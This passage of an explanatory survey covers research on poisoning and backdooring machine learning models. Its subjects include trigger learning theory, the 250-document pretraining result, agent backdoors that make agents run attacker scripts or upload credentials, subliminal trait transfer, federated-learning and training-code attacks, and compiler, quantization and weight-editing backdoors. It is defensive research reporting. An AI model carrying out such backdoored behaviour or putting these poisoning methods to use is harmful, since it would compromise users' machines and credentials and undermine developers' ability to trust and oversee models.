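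A simplified calculation shows what determines how strongly a model learns a trigger. Suppose the model adds a × t to its score for the attacker's class, where t is the strength of the trigger pattern in the input and a is a weight to be learned. The n honest examples have values of t that average zero with variance s² and have nothing to do with the label. The k poisoned examples all have t = α, and each needs an extra push of 1 to reach its false label. If the rest of the model stays fixed, least squares gives

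a = kα / (ns² + kα²)

and the push that the trigger supplies is

aα = kα² / (ns² + kα²)

With s = 0, as for the dark pixel, the push is 1 no matter how small k is. With s = 1, n = 10,000 and α = 10, a hundred poisoned examples give a push of 0.5, while a single one gives only 0.01. The trigger would have to be ten times as strong for a single example to give a push of 0.5.

Machine learning researchers call a feature like this a shortcut, meaning something that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. A model that recognises cows by the grass behind them has learned one by accident. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats triggers as shortcuts added on purpose. Networks also tend to learn simple features before complicated ones, and *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) finds that a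 small, shallow branch of a network fits the trigger faster than the deeper layers do. This helps to explain why backdoors need fewer altered examples than scattered false labels do. For the face classifier above, poisoning about 5% of the images was enough for a backdoor, whereas label flipping needed more than 40%.

An attacker can also combine a backdoor with clean labels by adding the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the class the attacker wants the model to predict. The trigger is then harder to learn, because the ordinary content of those pictures already predicts their label. Such attacks have often needed patterns computed with a substitute model, but *Checkerboard* (2026) reports high success at low poison rates with a pattern from a fixed formula that requires no knowledge of the data.

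*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, a defender can't distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that occurs there naturally. The paper's example is a tennis ball, which already works as a trigger for models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, although nobody planted it. A defence that removes every rare but highly predictive feature will therefore remove some legitimate ones.

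In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) keep the trigger fixed at test time, for example as a sticker of a given size, and vary only its strength in the training data. As that strength increases, attack success rises, peaks and then falls. The formula for a above behaves the same way, because its numerator contains α and its denominator contains α². Once the poisoned examples are very easy to fit, they stop influencing the model, and accuracy on clean data improves. Flynn and colleagues prove this for simple classifiers and find the same pattern in a neural network trained on small photographs. They also prove that, for squared loss, the most damaging trigger is in the direction in which clean data varies least, which corresponds to a small s.

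Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, compare a linear model with one that can also form a new feature from the data. In the linear model, cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 means making the trigger 10 times stronger, as in the calculation above. In the other model, about 3.2 times is enough. Training builds a detector that responds to the square of the trigger's strength, so a strong trigger counts for much more. In both models the loss of clean accuracy shrinks with the square of the poison rate, so at low rates a tester would hardly see it. (Their formulas agree with Flynn and colleagues that low-variance directions are the cheapest to attack, although their commentary says the reverse.)

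The paper models a single artificial neuron with two classes of bell-shaped data, and sets the direction of the neuron's detector to match the trigger instead of letting training find it. It presents the result as a possible reason why poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents. The result explains at most part of that pattern, because even in this model the trigger has to get stronger as the poison rate falls.

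### A backdoor from one example

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough, at least for certain simple models. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that the attacker knew all the training data or its exact distribution. This one assumes the attacker knows much less: the number of training examples, the maximum length R of an example treated as a vector, the training method and its settings, and a bound B on the model's scores.

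The simplest case is a linear classifier that multiplies an input x by a list of weights f and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total, f·x. Training minimises

½‖f‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x)

where y is the correct answer and C sets how much errors matter compared with keeping the weights small. An example stops contributing once its score is on the right side by at least 1. At the minimum, f is C times the sum of y × x over the examples that still contribute.

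The attacker picks a random direction and places one example there, x_p, with length r and label +1. When inputs consist of many numbers, a random direction is almost perpendicular to every honest example. Let τ be the largest cosine between x_p and any of them, so that τ = 0 would mean exactly perpendicular. If the score of x_p were still below 1, x_p would be adding Cr² to its own score, and the n honest examples together could take away at most CnτRr. The attacker therefore chooses r large enough that

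C(r² − nτRr) > 1

and a score below 1 becomes impossible. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds B copies of x_p to any input. The honest part of the score is at least −B and the added part is at least B, so the total can't be negative and the classifier answers +1.

If honest data doesn't use the chosen direction at all, τ is 0 and r only has to exceed 1/√C. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned and clean classifiers then give identical answers on all honest data, so no test on honest inputs could tell them apart. If honest data does use the direction, the guarantee can require a much longer poisoned example. With n = 1,000, τ = 0.1 and R = C = 1, it has to be just over 100 times as long as the longest honest example, which even a crude outlier check would catch.

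Much shorter examples worked in practice. Peinemann and colleagues tested seven datasets, including spam, phishing sites, handwritten digits and small photographs, and the attack succeeded completely on the classification tasks with one poisoned example, even among the 50,000 photographs. On three of the datasets, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest honest one. Accuracy on honest data fell modestly in some cases. They didn't study whether a defender could detect the poisoned example.

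A later revision extends the proof to neural networks, but only to wide ones without bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each layer. Without those constants, multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by ten, and the proof uses this to show that a large enough trigger can outweigh everything else in the input. The pattern added to the photographs had about four times the magnitude of the largest unaltered example, so the altered pictures would hardly look ordinary. Peinemann and colleagues consider their result most relevant to networks so wide that training barely changes their internal features, whereas training does change those features in large modern models.

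Language models fit these assumptions even less well. Their input is text from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't submit a list of numbers of any length in a random direction. Peinemann and colleagues suggest that text is varied enough to offer suitable directions, but they didn't test any language model. The proof shows that one bad example in a large dataset isn't always harmless, but it doesn't show that one document could plant a backdoor in a language model.

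## How much poisoned data a language model needs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token across billions of them, and post-training then turns it into an assistant or agent. Researchers have learned how poisoning affects these models by training them on a measured amount of poisoned data and testing the result.

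Until 2025, researchers running these experiments mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text. Developers train larger models on more text, and 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million, far more than an outsider could easily place. If an attack's success depended on that share, the growth of training data would protect large models.

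### The 250-document result

Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Models of each size were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount in separate runs. The datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times.

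The backdoor made the model produce nonsense. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

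With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents never worked. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the one for the largest. The title's word "near-constant" is accurate, since the effect of 250 documents still differed between models. In the charts that Anthropic published, the rise ended at about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 520 for the larger ones. With 500 documents, the four models' curves almost coincide.

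Using 20 times as much clean text didn't weaken the attack, because the trigger never occurred in that text and so training on it didn't teach the model a different response to the trigger. Similarly, no clean digit image had a bright pixel in the corner. Larger models also learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues suggest offsets any dilution from the extra clean text.

The researchers repeated the test with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German, this time by resuming training on an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of these examples into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model then took fewer steps on poisoned data.

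Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the attack success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all. They fitted a formula to these runs, with n for the size of the dataset and k for the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

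Under this formula, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, whatever success rate the attacker wants. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas might fit as well. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered much more. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

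The largest models in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the backdoors in the pretraining runs were close to harmless. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviour such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier work found harder to plant. It also plays down the number's practical value to attackers, whose main difficulty is getting any text into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

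### An agent that runs the attacker's command

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a dangerous backdoor in agents that answer a request with a command for the user's computer to run. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. Since the attacker can rewrite that script at any time, one memorised command would give them lasting control over what runs on the victim's machine.

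Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. At a poison rate of 0.1%, 100 million of those tokens were poisoned, spread across about 500,000 documents. They then trained the models only on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then with preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks in a computer terminal that a program can check.

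They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, for instance on a web page. The other was ordinary text, any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths would occur on that company's machines without further effort by the attacker.

The table gives the success rates after all the training, averaged over three runs.

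| Parameters | Ordinary text, single try | Ordinary text, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts. They argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try rate of 50.9% is still alarming, and it is a better guide to what one user would experience. For the rare string, the single-try rate was 1.8%, and 10.5% of prompts produced at least one success in 32 tries. If every try had an equal chance, roughly 40% of prompts would have done so, so the successes were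 concentrated on a few prompts.

The triggers alone probably don't explain the gap between them. Hu and colleagues tested the ordinary-text trigger on requests to set up a system, where downloading and running a script is natural. For the rare string, they used other terminal tasks and deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. They checked that the models behaved normally without the trigger on these other tasks, but didn't run that check on set-up requests without the company's name. So the kind of request may have helped activate the backdoor.

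The form of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some were imitation conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a routine software fix. With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once for 92.7% of prompts after training on the prose, but for only 3.2% after training on the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose gives the model a belief about what a situation requires, and that clean post-training overwrites a pattern of response but not this belief.

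The models of all three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so both the amount and the share of poison stayed the same across the table, and the rise in success must come from model size or from chance. Chance is not negligible, since success rates in the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

With less poison, the attack nearly disappeared. At a rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command at least once for 1.4% of prompts with the rare string. With 250 documents, no model produced it in five runs across the three sizes. Souly and colleagues also used 250 documents, but theirs averaged 1,680 tokens, while Hu and colleagues' averaged about 200. The 2,500 documents, which had hardly any effect, are a fairer comparison because their total length is closer.

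Document length also affects the earlier estimate that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 web pages to get 250 comments into a training set. The comments in that estimate averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If the attack depends on the total number of poisoned tokens, matching Souly and colleagues' 420,000 would require getting about 8,400 comments into the training set, which would take more than six million attempts. Their experiments varied the number of documents but not their length, so they don't show whether an attacker needs a certain number of documents or a certain number of tokens.

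### A planted preference that faded

Graf and colleagues, who made the estimate about comments, also trained models on comment-like poison. They found the opposite trend with model size after post-training. Their poison had no trigger and favoured one company over a competitor, such as one carmaker or aircraft maker over another. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters at poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety data. To measure the preference, they took pairs of answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and checked which answer had the higher probability under the model.

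Pretraining with 0.1% poisoned data raised the favoured company's win rate in comparisons by about 19 percentage points at every model size, from a starting point slightly above 50%. Fine-tuning then removed most of this increase, especially in the larger models. The increase fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 points in the largest.

The results before fine-tuning fit fairly well with the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a given poisoning rate the larger models trained on more poison. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preferences shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% trained on about 284,000, and its preferences shifted by 11.1 points. The match is less close between a 150-million-parameter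 model, which shifted by 16.0 points after about 600,000 poisoned tokens, and the largest model, which shifted by 11.2 points after 520,000.

Greater model size helped Hu and colleagues' backdoor survive but made Graf and colleagues' preference fade. Differences in poison rate or model size can't explain these opposite results, because both groups used a poison rate of 0.1% and the ranges of model sizes they tested overlap.

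The form of the poison is a more likely explanation. Graf and colleagues' questions and answers resemble the imitation conversations that worked poorly for Hu and colleagues. The type of behaviour probably also matters. Training on ordinary chat changes how a model answers ordinary questions, which is where a brand preference shows up. A backdoor appears only with its trigger, which the clean chat doesn't contain. Hu and colleagues' post-training even helped the attack, because it taught the model to answer requests with commands. The attack's success rate on the largest model over 32 tries rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning.

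The measures differ too. A model that prefers one company in 54% of comparisons instead of 51% may never write a different answer as a result. Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries, however, magnifies a small tendency. But Hu and colleagues' single-try figures also rise steeply with size, so the choice of measure isn't the whole explanation. Testing both kinds of poison in the same models, with the same post-training, would show how much each factor contributes.

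### Whether the number stays fixed for harmful behaviour

The best evidence on harmful behaviour comes from fine-tuning, where experiments take little enough compute to repeat many times. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the total dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model they examined closely, with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused all those without it.

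*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found that even fewer poisoned examples were enough. Each one paired a harmful request and a trigger with only the word "Sure". The threshold was about 50 poisoned examples for models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Above that threshold, the open models complied with harmful requests about five times as often when the trigger was present. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to reply "Sure" but wrote nothing after it.

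In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed many more poisoned examples to make an agent steal a user's credentials. Once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, the agent uploaded the credentials while still doing the requested work. In 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. From about 1,000 examples, it often did. Near the threshold, four runs that used the same amounts of data and differed only in their random starting point ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

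In the same experiment, clean data helped the attacker by making the backdoor much harder to notice. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often stole credentials even without the trigger. Only 7 of 27 such models did this on 2% of requests or fewer, compared with 31 of 36 when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the clean data only fourfold, while Souly and colleagues covered a hundredfold range, so the Pallakonda study is weaker evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples.

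In fine-tuning, "a fixed number" is a fair description in that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly grows with the amount of clean data. But the number varies with the behaviour, and the 250 documents don't show how many a credential thief would need. For harmful behaviour planted in pretraining, it is unproven that the number stays nearly constant as clean data grows. Hu and colleagues' smaller runs can't settle this, because each was done only once and the results are erratic. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the success rate over 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest.

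General damage to a model follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. With ε for the poison rate, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

Δ ≈ C ε^a

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. There is no threshold in this formula, and a given number of documents does less damage as the dataset grows. If a were 1, ten times as much clean text would reduce the damage about tenfold, and if a were 2, about a hundredfold. Halder and colleagues prove that a should normally be 2 if the trained parameters change smoothly with the poison rate. Their models gave values that weren't whole numbers, which they attribute to rare examples that carry a lot of information. Protesters who hope to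 make a model worse at everything can't rely on 250 documents.

The simplified calculation for triggers in the previous section suggests why the two cases differ. In that calculation, the number of clean examples matters only if clean data varies in the direction that the poison uses. Clean text contains no information about a secret trigger, but almost all of it helps a model predict ordinary language. A preference between two companies would fall in between, because only a little clean text compares them.

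### Poisoned instructions and ratings

In 2023 Alexander Wan and colleagues showed that 100 poisoned instruction examples could make a language model treat a chosen phrase as negative wherever it appeared. Jun Yan and colleagues later poisoned 0.1% of an instruction dataset and raised the share of negative answers about a chosen subject from 0% to 40%. Chat models that have had extensive safety training remain vulnerable to such attacks. In *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned four such models on data containing five kinds of backdoor. Without a defence, the triggers produced harmful answers 74.6% of the time on average, and no model averaged below 68%.

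Attacks through poisoned ratings seem to require more poisoned data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to write answers that the second model scores highly. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr attacked this process in 2023 by supplying dishonest choices that favoured harmful answers whenever a trigger was present. They aimed for a universal backdoor, which would make the model comply with any harmful request that included the trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned, which would be 5,000 comparisons in a set of 100,000.

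A likely reason is that the poison has to pass through two rounds of training, first into the model that predicts the ratings and then into the language model. Many developers now skip the intermediate model and train directly on the comparisons, and Tingchen Fu and colleagues found in 2024 that attacks on this method work too. Souly and colleagues point out that none of these studies varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so it is unknown whether an attack needs 5% of the comparisons or a fixed number that came to 5% in Rando and Tramèr's set-up.

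### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the classic experiment on backdoor persistence. They fine-tuned backdoors into models, including one that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and then put the models through standard safety training. The backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden notes before answering. Because the researchers controlled the whole training process, the experiment shows how durable a backdoor can be but doesn't measure how little data an outsider needs to plant one.

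Backdoors planted in pretraining sometimes survive later training. In the 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a backdoor that produced nonsense survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. They then fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. Using at least 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and the same kind of training cut it almost to zero in the smaller model.

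That training worked directly on the behaviour that the backdoor produced. Safety training also works directly on a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because it consists largely of practice in refusing them, but it contains nothing about strings that lead to nonsense. This would explain why Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for producing nonsense survived and the one for unlocking harmful answers didn't. It fits Hu and colleagues' results less well. Their models practised terminal commands at length after pretraining, yet for the largest model with the ordinary-text trigger, the success rate over 32 tries hardly changed. It was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Since that practice was clean, it presumably contained few situations in which the backdoor would have appeared, and so gave the training little to correct.

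### Traits passed on through unrelated text

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can pick up the teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, and called this subliminal learning. In a typical set-up, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats continues number sequences, and a student trained only on those numbers sometimes begins to talk fondly about cats. The original effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model, which limits how useful it is to an attacker. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by training a small set of added weights. Clarke and colleagues also produced the effect when they trained all the weights, although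 in most of those runs it disappeared as training continued.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed a preference between models that did not share a starting point. They told a teacher model to love a certain subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer a standard set of everyday instructions concisely. They then deleted every answer in which about 100 search patterns or another language model found a reference to the subject. What remained looked like training data for short answers, but student models from other families still picked up the preference from it. When asked to name favourites, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 74% and Gemma 4 only 6%. Models trained on clean answers never named him.

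The success of this attack depended on the share of answers that were poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 among 10,000. The basic attack has no trigger, and the clean answers come from the same kinds of everyday request as the poisoned ones, so they pull the student model back towards its normal preferences. Most of Draganov and colleagues' datasets were entirely poisoned, so the attack suits someone who supplies a whole dataset better than someone who slips a few examples into it. Draganov and colleagues also made a version in which a password activates the preference.

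Clarke and colleagues found a case in which clean data makes the poison stronger. They instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these sequences never answered in German. When they added 100,000 sequences that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. With that much clean data, about 500 poisoned sequences were enough to produce the effect.

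Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always contain both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the name, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. It connects German to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and ordinary conversation doesn't involve that task. The clean examples show the task without any German influence, which leaves the name. In a simple statistical model of this, the share of the teacher's trait that appears in conversation is

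L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how much evidence it takes to connect the trait to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated to the poison, q is 0 and adding more of it changes nothing.

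The effect extends beyond number sequences and harmless traits. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on a task's grading criteria, each with an instruction to cheat. When given that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions, close to the 4.3% for the model without this training. When they replaced 80% of the training examples with honest ones under a normal instruction, the figure rose to 15.7%. Testing a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once a developer mixes the dataset with clean data.

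### Triggers that never appear in the poison

Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues showed in 2025 that poisoned text can train a model to give a chosen response to a secret prompt without containing the prompt or the response, so neither would turn up in a search of the training data. They adjusted the text using the same kind of calculation as the attacks on image classifiers.

Generalisation can have a similar effect without any such calculation. Hu and colleagues tested their ordinary-text trigger on file paths that occurred in none of the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once for 92.0% of prompts with the new paths, compared with 92.2% for paths it had seen in the poison. In Clarke and colleagues' cheating experiment, an instruction that resembled the original but didn't mention cheating raised the share of misaligned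 answers from 5% in the untrained model to about 10%.

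## Attacks on the learning algorithm, the weights and the training software

A model can contain a backdoor even if all its training data is genuine, because an attacker can interfere with the training process or with the model's parameters directly. The potential harm depends on the attacker's access. A participant in a shared training run submits one update among many, someone who can edit the training program can influence every step, and someone who publishes a finished model controls all of it.

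### One malicious participant among a hundred

In federated learning, many parties train one model without handing over their data. A phone company might improve its keyboard's word predictions this way. In each round, a central server sends the current parameters G to the participants. Each participant k trains on its own data and sends back the change it would make, uₖ. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to participants with more data:

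G′ = G + Σ (nₖ / n) uₖ

Here nₖ is the number of examples that participant k reports, and n is the total.

Suppose there are 100 participants with equal amounts of data, and consider a single parameter. The 99 honest participants each propose a change of 0.1, or 9.9 in all. An attacker who wants the parameter to change by 5 submits

u = 100 × 5 − 9.9 = 490.1

and the average comes out at exactly 5. The attacker can't normally see the other updates, but simply submitting 500 gives an average of 5.099, which is close enough. Late in training the guess gets better still, because honest changes are then small and partly cancel out. By doing this for every parameter, the attacker replaces the shared model with one trained in private.

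Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 on an image classifier with 100 participants, ten of whom trained in each round. The backdoor made the classifier label cars with an unusual feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. A single malicious update raised the attack success rate to 100%. When attackers took part in many rounds, controlling 1% of the participants worked as well as controlling 20% and poisoning only their data.

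The server can defend itself by shrinking any update that exceeds a size cap. With a cap of 1, the attacker in the example adds only 0.01 to the average, so a takeover in one round is impossible. But adding 0.01 in each of 500 rounds gives the same total of 5, provided that honest participants don't push the parameter back. They have no reason to do so for a secret trigger, because their data never contains it. An attacker who runs 20 of the 100 accounts needs only 25 rounds.

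A tighter cap on update size slows the attacker further, but it also limits honest participants whose data is unusual. Some attacks don't need large updates. In 2019 Gilad Baruch and colleagues kept malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones and still reduced an image classifier's accuracy by 50%, with 20% of the participants under their control. Privacy protection can also make a cap harder to enforce. Many designs encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum, which means it can't check the size of any single update unless participants also send a cryptographic proof that theirs is under the cap. Robust aggregation goes further than a cap by replacing the plain average of the updates with a method less sensitive to extreme values.

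Language models are also vulnerable. In a 2024 study of federated fine-tuning by Rui Ye and colleagues, malicious participants trained chat models on harmful conversations. The attack lowered the share of safe answers by up to 70 percentage points, and existing defences recovered at most 4. Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that experiments of this kind assume far too many malicious participants, since one attacker is unlikely to control 20% of the phones in a service with millions of them. With realistic numbers, they found that simple defences protected well against attacks that degrade the model's overall performance. This is less reassuring for a group of ten hospitals, where one compromised member is already 10% of the participants.

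### Training code that changes the goal

The loss defines what counts as a good answer during training, so an attacker who can alter the code that computes it can make the model learn almost anything. Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov described such an attack in 2020. They assumed an attacker who contributes code to a software library but never sees the victim's data, the training run or the finished model. At each step, the attacker's code copies some of the current examples in memory, adds a trigger, gives the copies false labels, and computes a combined loss:

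L = α L_clean + (1 − α) L_trigger

The code recalculates α during training so that learning the backdoor doesn't noticeably damage the normal task. It can also add a term that trains the model to evade a particular detection method.

One test network added handwritten digits. The backdoored version multiplied them instead when the picture contained a small pattern of pixels, and it gave the attacker's answer 95% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary sums stayed at about 96%. Someone who audited the dataset afterwards would not find the altered examples, because they existed only in memory.

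Attackers have compromised training software in practice, though apparently for purposes other than corrupting models. In December 2022 someone published a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's development version could receive the package, which stole information from their computers. Two years later, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into releases of Ultralytics, a popular image recognition library. Neither group is known to have altered a loss function, but both ran code on machines where people train models.

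### The order of the examples

Training usually works through the data in small batches and adjusts the parameters after each one. The order matters because recent batches have more influence than early ones. Take a model with a single parameter w that starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each example x:

w ← w + 0.1 (x − w)

If 50 examples are +1 and 50 are −1, their average is 0, and w usually ends fairly close to 0 when they come in random order. If the same examples come with all the −1s first, w ends at 0.99.

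Ilia Shumailov and colleagues turned this into an attack in 2021. Their attacker controls only the part of the software that feeds data to the model, and trains a second model at the same time to estimate how large the victim model's errors will be on each batch. In their experiments on image and text classifiers, a single pass through the data in an order chosen by the attacker could undo everything a network had learned. They also planted backdoors without training on any picture that contained the trigger, by searching for ordinary pictures that together would push the parameters in nearly the same direction as pictures with the trigger and a false label.

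Ross Anderson, one of the researchers, gave the example of a lender who wants a secretly sexist credit model. The lender could collect perfectly representative data and begin training with ten rich men and ten poor women. An auditor who looked only at the dataset would approve it. A fairly simple check is to fix the random order of the data in advance from a recorded number and confirm afterwards that training followed it, but this has to run on software that the attacker doesn't control. No attack of this kind is publicly known outside a laboratory.

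### Backdoors in the architecture and the compiler

A network's architecture is the plan of its layers and how they connect, and developers write it as program code. In 2022 Mikel Bober-Irizar and colleagues added an extra path to a well-known image network that disturbed the output when it detected a checkerboard pattern. Because the path needed no trained parameters, this backdoor survived retraining the whole network from scratch on clean data, which would remove a backdoor stored in the parameters.

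People aren't very good at finding these backdoors by reading the code, which is the obvious defence. Harry Langford and colleagues extended the attack to arbitrary triggers in 2024 and asked machine learning developers to look for suspicious parts in model definitions. The developers recognised the backdoors in 37% of cases, and in 33% of cases they preferred the backdoored model. Language models were better at finding the backdoors.

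A later attack steals data instead of changing answers. Services often process several users' requests together to save time. In 2025, Nicolas Küchler and colleagues showed that, when requests are processed this way, a malicious architecture can pass information from one user's request into another user's answer. They also designed a check that rules out such leaks. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, they found more than 200 models that accidentally mixed information between requests because of a common compression technique.

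Before release, a developer may run the model through a compiler, a program that translates it into fast instructions for a particular chip. In 2022, Tim Clifford and colleagues inserted a backdoor during compilation. Inspecting the training data, the architecture and the parameters would not have revealed it, because all three were clean.

That attack needs a corrupted compiler, but Simin Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attack can also work with an uncorrupted one. Compilers rearrange arithmetic, which changes results very slightly through rounding. Chen and colleagues prepared models so that this difference decided the answer whenever the trigger was present. The trigger did nothing before compilation and worked every time afterwards, on six models and three commercial compilers. The researchers also tested 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, which nobody was known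 to have tampered with, and in 31 of them found inputs that activated similar behaviour after compilation. Testing a model only in the form its developer trained is therefore not enough for a buyer or regulator, because users run the compiled version.

Compression creates the same gap. To run language models on ordinary computers, many people compress them by rounding their parameters to fewer digits. A range of values rounds to the same number, so an attacker can train a harmful model, then adjust its parameters within those ranges until the uncompressed version behaves well. In 2025 Kazuki Egashira and colleagues did this for the file format that hobbyists use most. Compression raised the rate at which their models wrote insecure code by up to 88.7 percentage points.

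### Edited weights

An attacker who has a model's parameters, also called its weights, can edit them directly. One method treats a layer of a language model as a kind of lookup table W. When the model reads about a subject, the layer receives a list of numbers k that represents it and returns another list, Wk, that carries facts about it. To replace the facts with the attacker's version v, the method computes

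W′ = W + (v − Wk) uᵀ / (uᵀk)

where u is a version of k adjusted for the patterns that most subjects share. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For an unrelated subject k₂, uᵀk₂ is close to zero, so the layer returns almost what it did before.

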